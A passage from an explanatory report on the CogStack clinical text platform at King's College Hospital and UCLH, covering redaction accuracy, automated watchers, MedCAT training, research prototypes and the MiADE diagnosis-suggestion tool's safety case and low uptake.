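Like CRIS, the King's software searches a patient's documents for the identifiers that staff have entered in the record. CRIS looked only for set variants of each identifier, whereas the King's software also allows for misspellings. It came from an earlier project called Cognition and measures edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For example, "100 Meagow Streat" is two replacements away from "100 Meadow Street". The software moves through the document one character at a time, compares the text with each identifier, and masks any stretch that is close enough. The team can loosen this threshold to catch more misspellings, but doing so also masks more harmless words.

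The researchers could not test this on real notes because the law generally kept them from seeing identifiable text. They took the addresses of registered companies from public records, added errors like those in hospital notes, and placed the addresses in meaningless text. Each test used 1,000 addresses. They counted results by individual words of an address.

| Damage to the address | Recall | Precision |
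|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in 3% of characters | 95.5% | 93.9% |
| Typing errors in 10% of characters | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| Typing errors in 20% of characters | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| Abbreviations swapped, such as "Rd" for "Road" | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| End of the address missing | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Poor scan, 3% wrong characters and 3% stray spaces | 84.5% | 98.2% |
| Poor scan, 10% of each | 42.3% | 96.8% |
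| Poor scan, 20% of each | 11.0% | 92.3% |

The paper's abstract reports up to 94% precision and up to 96% recall, both from the top row, which is the mildest setting.

The test results also apply only to addresses. Jackson and colleagues chose addresses because people write them in more ways than they write names or phone numbers, which is a reasonable way to make the test hard. But names are short, so one wrong letter changes a larger part of them. Jackson and colleagues also gave the software the correct address every time. In a real record, an identifier such as a daughter's name may be missing from the structured fields, and edit distance cannot find it without a correct version to compare against. CRIS missed some identifiers for the same reason.

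The 11.0% is less worrying than the row above it, since a human reader would also struggle with a page that badly garbled. With 10% damage, the software missed more than half of the address words, many of which a patient reader could probably still piece together. At King's, 340,764 documents, or 4% of the total, needed OCR. The team's impression was that Tesseract did well on clean black-and-white pages laid straight on the scanner, but that its results got worse quickly on anything else. They didn't measure this, so nobody knows how many of those scans belonged in the rows with poor results.

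Jackson and colleagues advised hospitals to validate any masking tool extensively on each of their own datasets before using the output. King's later did this with a different kind of tool, AnonCAT, which Kraljevic, Shek and colleagues (2023) describe in *Validating transformers for redaction of text from electronic health records*. They built AnonCAT on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It learns to recognise identifiers from the words around them, so it can detect a relative's name after "lives with her daughter" even if the name appears nowhere else in the record.

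Clinical staff who already had access to identifiable records marked the identifiers in 2,648 randomly chosen King's documents. The team trained AnonCAT on four-fifths of these and tested it on the rest. It detected at least 99% of every type of identifier except initials, of which it detected 95%. Wherever the model and the human labels disagreed, the team rechecked the labels and corrected them. About 90% of the mistakes it found were identifiers that the humans had overlooked. The detection rates may be slightly too high, because an identifier that both the humans and the model overlooked would not have counted as a miss.

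The results from Guy's and St Thomas', a neighbouring trust, are more useful to other hospitals. The test set there was 328 documents about patients in a brain tumour study. Without further training, the AnonCAT model from King's detected 99% of names, but only 74% of dates of birth, 70% of phone numbers and 52% of hospital numbers. Philter, the rule-based tool that had exceeded 99% recall on a standard test set, detected every hospital number but only half of the postcodes and phone numbers. It also masked far too much other text, with a precision of 37% against 79% for AnonCAT. After the team retrained AnonCAT on about 260 of the local documents, its recall was at least 97% for every type. A trust that adopts a redaction tool from elsewhere therefore has to label a few hundred of its own documents first. Kraljevic and colleagues suggest these labels could come from the redaction that staff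 already do by hand when patients ask for their records.

King's has de-identified and stored over 2 million documents in this way, according to *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers* (Au Yeung, Shek and colleagues, 2024). This is a modest share of the documents on the platform, which had already processed about 12 million free-text documents by 2021, according to HDR UK's *CogStack information retrieval and extraction platform* (2021). If the de-identified documents resemble the test sample, they contained about a million sets of initials, and de-identification would have missed roughly 50,000 of them, though initials alone seldom identify anyone.

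### What the Genomes team gained

The published evidence that CogStack improved recruitment is thin. Jackson and colleagues report that, in users' opinion, project staff could work through large quantities of records with clinical teams and find what they needed to confirm a candidate. Previously, this had required technical skill, personal knowledge of the patients or a manual search. They do not report how many patients were found or recruited with CogStack, or compare recruitment with the months before it or with another centre. They say this is because searches are hard to score, since the relevance of a result depends heavily on context. That is true of a single search, but recruits per month would have been much easier to count.

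The same applies to the description of each recruit's illness. Having everything in one place must have made this quicker, but nobody seems to have timed it.

### From five ideas for alerts to eighteen watchers

Once the records were in one place and nearly up to date, King's could also have software search them on a schedule and alert a clinical team when it found a match. In 2018 the hospital was exploring five such alerts, using a commercial add-on to Elasticsearch that sends messages by email or to chat software. *Enhancing clinical data retrieval with Smart Watchers* (Al-Agil, Obee and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 automated searches, or watchers, in use at King's.

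| Idea in 2018 | Closest watcher in the 2024 list |
|---|---|
| Abnormal blood results that suggest harm from methotrexate (an arthritis drug) or early rheumatoid arthritis | A daily list of rheumatology patients on methotrexate who have abnormal liver tests, and of clinic patients who have died in the past day |
| An earlier bad reaction to sulfasalazine, another arthritis drug | None |
| Late doses of medicines on the wards | None |
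| Patients going home on blood thinners, for the anticoagulant team | Daily lists of warfarin and heparin orders for inpatients |
| A high National Early Warning Score, which combines pulse, breathing and other readings | None |

Only the methotrexate idea clearly became a working alert, and it changed from a kidney test to liver tests. The alert had been in use for some years, as HDR UK listed safer methotrexate prescribing among CogStack's successes in 2021. The blood-thinner lists cover patients still in hospital, whereas the original idea was for patients about to leave. Other hospital software may have taken on the remaining ideas, since an early warning score is structured data and doesn't need a text platform.

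Most of the 18 watchers perform simpler tasks than alerting. Eight support audits, for example with a weekly list of scan reports or a daily list of every inhaler order. Four are for research or research pilots, and the other six, including the methotrexate and blood-thinner lists, are for service improvement.

At a set time, a script runs several searches, combines the results and emails a spreadsheet to the people who asked for it. One research pilot uses such a script to find inpatients with a recorded penicillin allergy, because many such records are wrong and keep patients off the best antibiotic. The script combines five indexes: current inpatients, allergies, drug orders, demographics and notes. It also searches the allergy text for particular words, so that "anaphylaxis" ranks above "stomach upset". A pharmacist then uses the list to visit patients and discuss whether to remove the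 allergy label.

The scripts rely on keywords and fixed rules, so a watcher can miss a patient because of a misspelt drug name or a poorly scanned document. The team reduces this risk by also searching for near matches. Al-Agil and colleagues leave the use of MedCAT's extracted concepts for future work.

The watchers do well on several of the tests of routine use. A named CogStack team at King's builds them, reviews them every quarter and switches off those that nobody needs. The lead clinician must approve each recipient, and staff who leave stop receiving the lists because the hospital closes their email accounts. The team received no outside funding for the project. Anyone who wants to publish the data must also apply to the KERRI committee.

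Al-Agil and colleagues describe the checks on data access in some detail but mention no hazard log or clinical safety case. Shortly after launch, three watchers misclassified patients because some data were missing, and the team changed the scripts to report the gap. Such an error hardly matters in an audit, but a patient missing from a list of people whose livers may be failing on methotrexate is the kind of hazard that a safety case exists to record. It is arguable whether an emailed spreadsheet counts as a health IT system under the NHS standards, but the rheumatology team presumably acts on it.

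Al-Agil and colleagues estimate that the watchers save 1,999 hours a year, worth £33,000 to £44,000 at junior doctors' rates. They timed clinicians looking up the same information one patient at a time and compared this with the scripts. The estimate assumes that staff would otherwise have done every search by hand, each day or week, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have compiled a daily list of every inhaler order in the hospital. Even if the estimate is right, the saving probably would not cover one engineer's salary. The better argument for the watchers is that they make some checks possible. Al-Agil and colleagues did not measure whether patients fare better as a result. They suggest reviewing past cases to find out, and running randomised trials to measure response times and patient satisfaction.

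### A warning from the notes in 2020

The best-known alert from King's concerned the hospital as a whole. In *Real-time clinician text feeds from electronic health records*, Teo, Dinu and colleagues (2021) counted documents that mentioned symptoms of COVID-19, such as "dry cough", "fever" and "anosmia" (loss of smell), and compared them with documents that did not mention these symptoms or recorded their absence ("no dry cough"). They used no machine learning. They left out the word "Covid" because wards and job titles had begun to include it.

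They then shifted the resulting curve in time against the curve of positive laboratory tests, from January to November 2020, to find the closest match. At King's, the match was closest when the text ran four days ahead of the tests (a correlation of 0.78). At Guy's and St Thomas', it was closest with no lead (0.76). The King's feed included notes from the emergency department, while the other trust's covered only patients already admitted. That probably explains much of the difference, since emergency doctors record symptoms before test results arrive. Slow and scarce testing in the first wave would also have lengthened the lead.

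HDR UK's *Real time analytics of unstructured and structured records* describes this as up to four days' warning of surges in admissions. But Teo and colleagues measured the lead against laboratory tests, and they call the feed a noisy barometer that does not attempt to forecast. They also found two ways it could mislead. Influenza in earlier winters produced a similar signal, and mentions of anosmia rose again after a scientific paper on 17 May 2020 made doctors more aware of it. That rise would look like a new wave to anyone who tracked only that word.

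Permission was unusually easy to get because regulations from 2002 allowed hospitals to process confidential information for COVID-19 purposes, and the researchers looked only at counts. They also took advice from the KERRI committee.

### The move to Epic

King's switched to Epic on the morning of 5 October 2023, together with Guy's and St Thomas'. Epic replaced hundreds of IT systems across the two trusts, and this was its largest single launch anywhere, according to King's College Hospital's *New electronic patient record goes live* (2023).

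This changed the databases CogStack had been reading, since its feeds at King's drew mostly on Microsoft SQL tables behind the old record. Each watcher's script also searched for particular fields, and Al-Agil and colleagues list automatic adjustment to changed sources as future work. So somebody would have had to rewrite the feeds and check every script by hand. King's had already adopted Apache NiFi, a general tool for moving data between systems, which probably helped. CogStack's developers have been retiring the original pipeline in favour of NiFi.

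Public accounts agree that the platform is still in use, but they don't explain how the team reconnected it:

- The Health Research Authority's summary of the February 2024 approval describes a copy of the King's record that runs 15 minutes behind the live system, with a redacted version alongside. This is the design that the ethics committee approved. The 15 minutes also appears in Bean's older slides, so the wording may simply have carried over.
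- HFMA's *Case study update* (2024), from the professional body for NHS finance staff, reported in May 2024 that the original hospitals were still using CogStack.
- Au Yeung and colleagues, who work on CogStack, described it as deployed at King's in November 2024.
- NIHR Maudsley BRC's current page on CogStack lists King's among its sites, but the only Epic connection it names is at South London and Maudsley.

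CogStack therefore very likely remained in use after King's replaced its old record system, at least as a searchable store of notes made before October 2023. It is less certain that notes from Epic now reach it as quickly, or that all 18 watchers still run. Al-Agil and colleagues submitted their paper 18 days after Epic's launch and describe the old databases, so their list probably describes King's before Epic.

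Health Catalyst's *Building a Robust Long Term Healthcare Data Archive Saves Millions* (2024) reports that the two trusts tried to build an archive for their old systems themselves and ran into rising costs and delays. Health Catalyst sells archives, so it has an interest in telling the story this way. Digital Health News' *Guy’s and St Thomas’ has ‘reporting issues’ with £450m Epic EPR* (2025) cites a January 2025 board paper showing that Guy's and St Thomas' was still extracting data from the new system by hand for some key reports, almost sixteen months after the launch.

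## University College London Hospitals: CogStack beside a new record system

University College London Hospitals (UCLH) moved to Epic in 2019, and the CogStack platform that Noor and colleagues described in 2022 was built around the new system. King's, which moved in 2023, had to reconnect a platform it was already using. Epic replaced separate departmental systems at UCLH but did not take in all their data, so the platform reads from both Epic and archived data from the older systems.

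### Daily batches and one-off loads

Epic keeps a copy of its data in Caboodle, a warehouse for reporting and analysis. CogStack collects new documents from Caboodle once a day. Caboodle stores them in tables with a known layout, so engineers describe that layout once and convert each batch into a form that CogStack's databases accept.

The archives need more work because many records from before 2019 are scanned pages, PDFs or Word files that the Caboodle feed leaves out. Each source needs its own route into the platform, and software first turns the scans into text, as at King's. An archive that no longer changes needs loading only once.

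The first version of CogStack, at King's, used a hand-written script for each source. UCLH instead uses Apache NiFi, which shows every flow as a diagram on one screen, with its status and the number of documents processed, so one person can monitor them all. Engineers can still write the individual steps in almost any programming language, and can change how often a flow runs from the same screen. Someone still has to work out how each old system stored its records, and UCLH wrote its own NiFi workflows for the warehouse and the archives.

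By 2022 the platform held about 31.5 million documents:

| Kind of document | Millions |
|---|---|
| Older records from the archives | 16 |
| Notes that clinicians typed | 10.5 |
| Letters | 3 |
| Reports on scans | 2 |

Just over half came from the archives, so a search limited to the Epic feed would miss most of what UCLH had typed about its long-standing patients.

CogStack saves the documents in three databases. Elasticsearch handles text searches, PostgreSQL holds ordinary tables, and Neo4j stores networks, such as the relations between SNOMED CT terms. NiFi also passes new documents to MedCAT, and the concepts that MedCAT finds go into all three databases.

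### How MedCAT learns what "hr" means

In a hospital note, "hr" can mean heart rate or hour. Labelling thousands of examples of every such abbreviation by hand would be impractical, because the UK edition of SNOMED CT has more than 659,000 concepts. Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* how MedCAT gets most of its training without labels.

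MedCAT first cleans the text and corrects misspellings, but leaves abbreviations alone. It then searches the document for names in the dictionary, adding a word at a time while the words could be part of a longer name, so it can find "kidney failure" as well as "kidney".

During the first stage of training it skips "hr", because the abbreviation is ambiguous, and uses the places where somebody typed "heart rate" in full. In the large American vocabulary on which the team tested this idea, about 95% of concepts had at least one name that no other concept shared. For each such mention, MedCAT takes the words on either side, typically nine each way for a wide view and two for a narrow one. Each word already has a list of 300 numbers, called a vector, from a method that gives similar numbers to words used in similar company. The average of these vectors represents the context, and MedCAT uses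 it to update the vector for the concept:

new concept vector = old concept vector + (1/n) × (1 − s) × context vector

Here n is the number of times the concept has come up in training, and s is the similarity between the old concept vector and the new context, from 0 to 1. At the 50th mention of heart rate, MedCAT adds 0.2% of the context vector if the context is familiar (s = 0.9) and 1.6% if it is unusual (s = 0.2). This keeps repetitive notes from outweighing the rarer ways of mentioning a heart rate. MedCAT also pushes the concept vector away from randomly chosen words so that very common words don't dominate it.

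MedCAT can then use the surrounding words to interpret "hr". In "hr 120, BP 90/60" they resemble the words around "heart rate", and in "review in 1 hr" they resemble those around "hour". MedCAT links the abbreviation to a concept only if the similarity passes a set threshold.

In the second stage, clinicians correct the software's suggestions in a web tool called MedCATtrainer. The same formula applies, but a person now supplies the correct concept. UCLH trained its general model on a million randomly chosen records, then on 500 documents that two people had annotated.

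The last stage trains the small classifiers that label a mention of a condition as denied, past or about someone else. At UCLH, one of them also judged whether the mention was relevant. Before training, the software replaces the name of the condition with a neutral placeholder, so a classifier that learns from "no sign of" before "fever" can recognise the same phrase before "chest pain".

Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues tested the extraction on UCLH notes about patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 from early 2020. A model trained at King's had an F1 score of 0.903 at UCLH without any local training. Further training on unlabelled UCLH text raised this only to 0.905, and 499 human-checked examples raised it to 0.926. King's redaction software lost far more accuracy when it moved to Guy's and St Thomas', probably because hospitals share a medical vocabulary but not a format for hospital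 numbers. The test covered 14 groups of common conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on rarer subjects.

### One researcher's request

Suppose an ear specialist at University College London wants to study old clinic letters about tinnitus. The specialist applies through Data Explorer, UCLH's system for requesting clinical data, and states that the project needs CogStack. The specialist gets an account once the information governance lead has approved the project's data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

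The letters stay on UCLH's servers, which nobody can reach from outside the hospital network. If the project needs de-identified text, CogStack's masking software prepares a batch for that user. The specialist gets a manual and an induction session on Kibana, the search page also used at King's. A data scientist on the same project would more likely use JupyterHub, a web page for writing and running programs. New JupyterHub accounts include example scripts that connect to the databases and call MedCAT.

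Noor and colleagues mention no patient or lay member in this process, whereas a patient or carer chairs the committee that approves projects at South London and Maudsley. Approval at UCLH may therefore depend more on staff. Ive, Olukoya and colleagues (2025) used notes from more than 2,000 neurosurgical patients in *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Assisted Prediction Model for Unplanned Intensive Care Admissions*, and cite approval from UCLH's Information Governance Board. They did not register the study or write a protocol for it.

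### Where the projects got to

Noor and colleagues present their projects together as uses of the platform, and the later papers use similar language. Sorted by how close each has come to patients, they look rather different:

| Furthest stage reported | Projects |
|---|---|
| Finished study of past records | Symptoms before diagnosis of normal pressure hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain); patients with vestibular schwannoma (a tumour on the hearing and balance nerve) |
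| Simulation | Recruitment to a sepsis trial |
| Prototype | Causes of allergic reactions; ear symptoms; atrial fibrillation and blood thinners; intensive care after neurosurgery; information for spinal patients; an interface for clinical coders (as of 2022) |
| Used with current patients | Alerts about missed follow-up; recruitment to a brain tumour trial; MiADE, which suggests diagnoses while a doctor types |

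The finished hydrocephalus project traced the order in which symptoms appeared, because doctors often diagnose the condition late. The team hoped eventually to build an alert that would suggest patients for the clinic. *Concept Recognition and Characterization of Patients Undergoing Resection of Vestibular Schwannoma* used the records of people who had surgery between 2009 and 2018, and a study like this can be useful without leading to a tool.

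The atrial fibrillation project used software to analyse 1.4 million discharge summaries and find patients who were on a poor choice of blood thinner or none. In 2022 several other trusts were testing the software, and Noor and colleagues suggested that it could support alerts about individual patients.

### Replaying a sepsis trial

LeoPARDS was a trial of the heart drug levosimendan in septic shock, a severe infection in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Patients had to join within 24 hours of the shock starting. At UCLH, research nurses spent four to six hours a day reading the notes of everyone newly admitted to intensive care. Tissot, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Processing for Mimicking Clinical Trial Recruitment in Critical Care*, tested whether software could have found the same patients.

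The researchers used records from 2014 and 2015, when intensive care still had its own system. Text analysis picked out mentions of infection and of conditions that ruled a patient out. Structured data supplied readings such as pulse and temperature, and details of the drugs given to raise blood pressure. The researchers then applied a set of rules to each hour of a patient's stay to find when, if ever, the patient qualified. The intensive care data came from a research database with section 251 support.

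The software identified 376 patients, including all 34 UCLH recruits whose electronic records were available. It found 90% of the patients whom the nurses had screened (95% confidence interval 85% to 93%). Of the 203 patients that both found, the software gave the same date as the nurses for 95, an earlier date for 94 (46%) and a later date for 14.

The 173 patients whom only the software found are harder to interpret. Clinicians read the notes of a random sample and judged that few belonged in the trial. Some were already dying. Others had a different explanation for the same readings, such as a patient taking preventive antibiotics after an operation, with a fast pulse caused by pain. The rules could not distinguish these patients from suitable ones, so a nurse would still have had to read each candidate's notes. The software might have shortened the daily reading and caught some patients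 sooner, which matters when the window is a single day.

Tissot and colleagues concluded that the method could improve recruitment if a hospital ran it in real time. That condition is hard to meet at UCLH. With a daily batch, a note typed just after the day's copy would take almost 24 hours to reach the platform, too late for the patient to join the trial.

### Prototypes that still need a reader

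Another project used data from outside the trust. A consultant pharmacist wanted to know why patients in England had been given medicines to which they reacted badly, so UCLH loaded 20,788 National Reporting and Learning System incident reports from 2012 to 2016 into the platform. The pharmacist labelled 170 of them with causes such as missing documentation or night-time working, and the team trained a classifier on these.

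Its average F1 was 0.62. It scored 1.0 for reports involving temporary staff and 0.93 for those about microbiology advice, since a few keywords identify both. It scored 0.45 for reports of staff not following policy, which are worded in many ways. The 170 examples, spread over so many causes, were too few to learn from. An average of 0.62 might be good enough to group reports for a pharmacist to read, but not to count how often each cause occurs.

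Letters from ear clinics were difficult to analyse for similar reasons. For *Automating the extraction of otology symptoms from clinic letters* (2025), Joshi, Noor and colleagues collected 1,148 letters that eleven consultants at UCLH's ear, nose and throat hospital had written between 2009 and 2011. They trained MedCAT to find six symptoms, and its average F1 was 0.73. Ear pain (0.91) and tinnitus (0.88) were easy to find because doctors use few words for them. MedCAT also did well on fluid from the ear (0.85), although the usual word, "discharge", can mean leaving hospital.

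Hearing loss scored 0.61 and poor balance 0.43. Some of the errors arise because MedCAT adds unfamiliar phrases to its list of synonyms when an annotator marks them as symptoms. It wrongly labelled "poor" in "her appetite is poor" as hearing loss and "troublesome" in a remark about a wet ear as impaired balance, presumably because both words had entered the list from sentences where they did describe hearing or balance. It also missed "the quality of her balance remains somewhat impaired". Agreement between two human annotators on balance reached an F1 of only 0.53, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the symptom.

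The models for context averaged 0.69. They had particular trouble identifying which ear a letter referred to, because consultants often say "left" in the first line and never repeat it. Joshi and colleagues want to pool hearing data from hospitals across the country, which would involve too many letters to check by hand. They conclude that the models would make many mistakes if run without supervision.

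Ive and colleagues tested a prototype that predicts which patients will need intensive or high-dependency care after a planned brain or spine operation. Most patients go to a ward, but some need intensive care, and those whose admission there was unplanned do worse. The study covered 2,268 UCLH patients from April 2019 to September 2021, of whom 349 had a planned stay in intensive or high-dependency care and 87 an unplanned one. MedCAT extracted concepts from their notes, and a model that combines many decision trees made predictions from the counts of these concepts. It had a recall of 87%. Ive and colleagues say that it cut the share of unplanned cases missed by human experts from 36% to 4%.

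That cut is theoretical, because no surgeon has used the model. The comparison also depends on just 87 unplanned patients, and recall alone is not enough to judge the model, because one that sent everyone to intensive care would miss nobody. The team had checked MedCAT on notes about hydrocephalus and vestibular schwannoma, where it scored 0.92 and 0.93, but ran out of time to check it on the patients in this study and assumed it would do about as well. Ive and colleagues say the work needs further research and integration into clinical practice.

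Another surgical project had begun to connect to the record system. Booker, Penn and colleagues (2024), in *Early evaluation of a natural language processing tool to improve access*, used MedCAT to recognise the planned operation in a spinal patient's clinic letter and link it to suitable educational material through a dashboard in the EHR. They tested the tool on past letters by comparing its results with the operation each patient eventually had.

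### Why nobody needed a live feed

Noor and colleagues say the data came in a daily batch because every use so far had either been retrospective or worked without a live feed. UCLH already had a separate live data warehouse, EMAP, which CogStack could read from if a project required it, so the engineering for faster data was partly in place in 2022.

This reflects who used UCLH's platform, which grew up mainly around research projects. A researcher studying symptoms over ten years does not need yesterday's notes, but an intensive care nurse does. King's had started with the problem of recruiting current patients, and its store ran 15 minutes behind the live record. The UCLH platform's staff had little experience with what a bedside tool needs, such as a clinical safety case or someone to respond when an alert is wrong.

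Even so, the missing feed is probably a smaller obstacle than finding a clinic that will agree to receive the results and act on them. Many useful alerts can wait a day, including one about a patient with atrial fibrillation who left hospital without a blood thinner. MiADE must respond instantly, but it runs MedCAT on the note the doctor has just typed and doesn't need the daily copy.

### Patients lost to follow-up

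The gastrointestinal department was such a clinic. After a consultation, a doctor may type "refer to dietician" in the notes but forget to place the referral in the EHR. The patient may then hear nothing, and the hospital may not notice. In *Predicting Clinical Intent from Free Text Electronic Health Records*, Noor, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to detect these intentions in notes from UCLH's weight-loss surgery clinic, so that other software could compare them with the orders placed.

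Three annotators marked 22 kinds of intention in 3,000 notes from 2019 to 2021, from requesting blood tests to discharging the patient. They found that doctors always expressed an intention within one sentence or phrase, so the software only had to classify sentences. The team dropped 11 kinds for which they had fewer than 50 examples. For the other 11, they further trained a version of the language model BERT that others had already trained on American hospital notes. Its average precision was 91% and its recall 90%.

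The averages cover large differences between kinds of sentence. The model recognised 99% of the sentences that sent patients to a one-stop clinic, but only 73% of those that added someone to the surgical waiting list, arguably the step it matters most not to miss. It could not recognise the 11 dropped kinds. Comparing its output with orders would also cause errors if a doctor had booked the right scan under an unexpected name. In 2022 the alerts were still only a proposal.

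The alerts have since come into use. In May 2024, HFMA gave lost follow-up as its example of the effect on patients. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *New spinout CogStack is unlocking the power of healthcare data through AI* (2025) reports that the alerts have identified hundreds of events for UCLH's gastroenterology clinic to act on. This is the clearest case of the UCLH platform changing patients' care, because a clinic that acts on such an alert books an appointment that would not otherwise have been made.

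The evidence for it is an announcement about the launch of a company that sells CogStack. "Hundreds" could be a large or small share of the clinic's missed appointments. The announcement gives no figures for false alarms or for patients found to have come to harm. It also doesn't say whether the alerts run every day, as they would in a routine service, or came from one large search through the backlog. If staff come to rely on the alerts, they may stop checking for themselves, which would make each sentence the software misses more dangerous. A hazard log should cover that risk, but none of the published accounts mentions one.

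The platform's developers also report its use in STOP'EM, an ongoing trial of whether medication can prevent epilepsy in people who have surgery for a meningioma, a type of brain tumour. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC's page on CogStack, the software raised the "eligibility yield" at University College London from 0% to 10.9% and cut clinicians' workload by 22%, as measured by a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. The page gives no patient numbers, but a yield of 0% means that the comparison method found no eligible patients, which suggests the comparison was small or short.

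Still, this trial suits the platform better than LeoPARDS did. Surgeons usually plan meningioma operations well ahead, so a day-old list is recent enough. According to ISRCTN's *A trial to prevent epilepsy in people having surgery for a meningioma* (2023), the trial was still recruiting in November 2026, so a proper count of the patients CogStack found remains possible.

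## MiADE: a diagnosis-suggestion tool from safety approval to low use

MiADE (Medical information AI Data Extractor) suggests coded diagnoses for doctors at University College London Hospitals (UCLH) to accept or reject when they save a note. Its makers wanted to fill the gaps in problem lists that the UCLH audit had found, without changing how doctors typed their notes. A government AI award of £644,000 in August 2020 funded the work.

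MiADE adds entries to the live record of a patient who may still be in the room, so it needed a clinical safety case as well as research approval. The trust approved it, and doctors began using it in February 2024. After the first five weeks, only one or two used it in a typical week.

### One note, from typing to suggestion

Take an invented clinic note about a man with type 2 diabetes and a form of heart failure that doctors abbreviate to HFrEF:

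*Problem list: T2DM, HFrEF, ?gout.*

*Discussion: Breathless on stairs, no chest pain. Brother has asthma.*

The doctor types this into Epic as usual. Clinicians with access to MiADE see a switch for NoteReader, the part of Epic that passes notes to outside software. If the switch is on when the doctor saves the note, Epic sends the text to a MiADE server inside the hospital's network. Epic also sends the patient's details and existing problems, allergies and medicines, according to the trial protocol, University College London's *Feasibility study of 'MiADE' point of care natural language processing* (2024).

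The server first cleans the text and looks for headings such as "Problem list" or "Diagnoses". Doctors usually write bare lists under these headings, which are much easier to analyse than sentences. Any text without a heading counts as prose. MiADE's present settings ignore both prose and sections with irrelevant headings, so the breathlessness and the brother's asthma are not analysed.

MedCAT then matches the three items in the list to SNOMED CT and labels the context of each. MiADE can change these labels based on the heading. For example, if a model labels a condition under "previous medical history" as irrelevant, MiADE changes the label to historic. Here the question mark marks the gout as suspected, so MiADE either converts it with a lookup table or drops it, as it does with denied conditions. It also removes duplicates and anything on a list of unwanted concepts, which staff can edit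 without retraining the models.

*Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (McErlean, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the server takes 3.25 seconds on average to process a note. Epic compares the results with the patient's existing entries and shows each result beside the draft note, marked as new or already recorded. The doctor can click to add a diagnosis or ignore the list. Epic discards the remaining suggestions when the doctor files the note, so they never become part of the legal record.

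### Why the scores fall between extraction and suggestion

Before the launch, Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested MiADE on 50 discharge summaries. Two people labelled each summary independently and a third settled their disagreements. The results for diagnoses were:

| What the test measured | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a diagnosis and choosing its code | 144 | 29 | 25 | 83.2% | 85.2% |
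| Offering the right suggestion to the doctor | 79 | 43 | 26 | 64.8% | 75.2% |

In the first test, MedCAT is marked correct for finding a diagnosis even if the patient does not have it. If a summary says "no evidence of pneumonia", finding pneumonia counts as correct in the first test, but suggesting it counts as a false alarm in the second.

This also reduced the number of diagnoses to find, from 169 in the first test to 105 in the second. MiADE missed 25 in the first test and 26 of the smaller total in the second, so recall fell. Precision fell because correct results nearly halved while false alarms rose from 29 to 43.

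The models that judge context should have filtered out those extra false alarms. Jiang-Kells and colleagues tested these models separately on 121 diagnoses that MedCAT had found correctly. The models kept all 96 that belonged in the suggestions, a recall of 100%, but they also kept 23 of the 25 that did not belong. Suspected, past and irrelevant conditions were rare in the training notes, and the made-up examples the team added to balance them don't seem to have been enough.

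Other errors came from words with two meanings. MedCAT took "analgesia", which the doctor had used for pain relief, to mean that the patient could not feel pain. Jiang-Kells and colleagues also warn that MedCAT might read "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected" as "lung cancer". Most of the terms it missed were misspellings or phrases that were not in its dictionary.

The 64.8% precision is probably too low a forecast for the live tool, because the team switched off heading detection to test how the software handled prose. MiADE relies on headings in live use because it is weak on prose. But the test used only discharge summaries, and most live use turned out to be in outpatient clinics. The sample was also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 55.9% to 72.7%.

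Because MiADE relies on headings, doctors get useful suggestions only if they divide their notes into labelled sections. This is a small step back towards the structured entry that MiADE was meant to spare them.

### Hazards, controls and the safety committee

MiADE needed approval both as a research study and as a live tool. A research ethics committee in Hampshire approved the study on 2 August 2023, according to ISRCTN's *Feasibility study of MiADE, a system for analysing text* (2023). The committee had asked the team to exclude patients who lacked the capacity to consent from the consultations that a researcher would observe. The team also prepared a safety case under the two NHS standards for makers and users of health software, because the ethics approval did not cover whether the software was safe for patients' records.

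The team began with workshops in which clinicians, informatics specialists and software engineers listed what could go wrong. Jiang-Kells and colleagues sort the risks into three groups:

- MiADE itself could fail, for example by crashing or leaking data.
- Connecting it could expose faults in a part of Epic that the hospital did not otherwise use.
- Clinicians could change their behaviour, chiefly by failing to check the suggestions.

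A hazard log splits such groups into single entries. The entry below is invented, but it is based on the error found in testing.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The problem list states that a patient cannot feel pain |
| Cause | MedCAT misinterprets "analgesia", and the doctor adds the suggestion without checking it |
| Possible harm | Staff on another ward give the patient too little pain relief |
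| Existing controls | The suggestion appears beside the note, and nothing enters the record without a click |
| Further control | Staff add the concept to the list that MiADE never suggests |
| Remaining risk | Similar mistakes with words that nobody has yet noticed |

The further control removes one error completely and leaves all the others. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the doctor's check.

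The team has not published its hazard log, but the protocol contains a shorter table of risks and controls. The trial later showed how well each control worked:

| Risk and its rating in the protocol | Control | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| MiADE makes a wrong suggestion (possible) | A clinician has to review a suggestion to add it | Clinicians rejected 77% of suggestions in the first seven weeks, but nobody checked whether the accepted ones were right |
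| Clinicians use it inappropriately (possible) | Only clinicians who have completed the training get access | Many clinicians did not recall doing the training |
| MiADE malfunctions (unlikely) | It runs separately from Epic, which stops waiting if no reply comes | Clinicians sometimes found it slow or "stuck" |
| MiADE performs poorly and hinders clinicians (unlikely) | Clinicians can ignore it or switch it off | Most never used it or soon stopped |

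The last risk, which the protocol rated unlikely, is closest to what happened. It did little harm because the control was easy to use.

The trust's Clinical Safety Committee received the finished safety case. After further approvals within the trust, MiADE could go live for an evaluation with up to 100 users. The protocol attributes this cap to the server's specification, and the team had tested the server with 100 people using it at once. Limiting the number of users also limits how many patients a fault could affect.

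University College London argued in the protocol that MiADE was not a medical device. It compared the tool, which turns text into codes, to voice recognition, which turns speech into text, with a clinician checking the output in both cases. It also noted that a similar commercial product at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, was not on the regulator's device register. It classed MiADE as a communication tool under the evidence standards of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Those standards require less evidence for communication tools than for tools that inform clinical decisions.

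The comparison with voice recognition is reasonable for typing. But the protocol also lists allergy and drug-interaction warnings as a main reason for wanting the codes, and a wrong code could trigger a false warning or change how a later doctor treats the patient. The gap in the register is weak evidence because it may only reflect how one manufacturer classified its own product.

### Fitting into Epic

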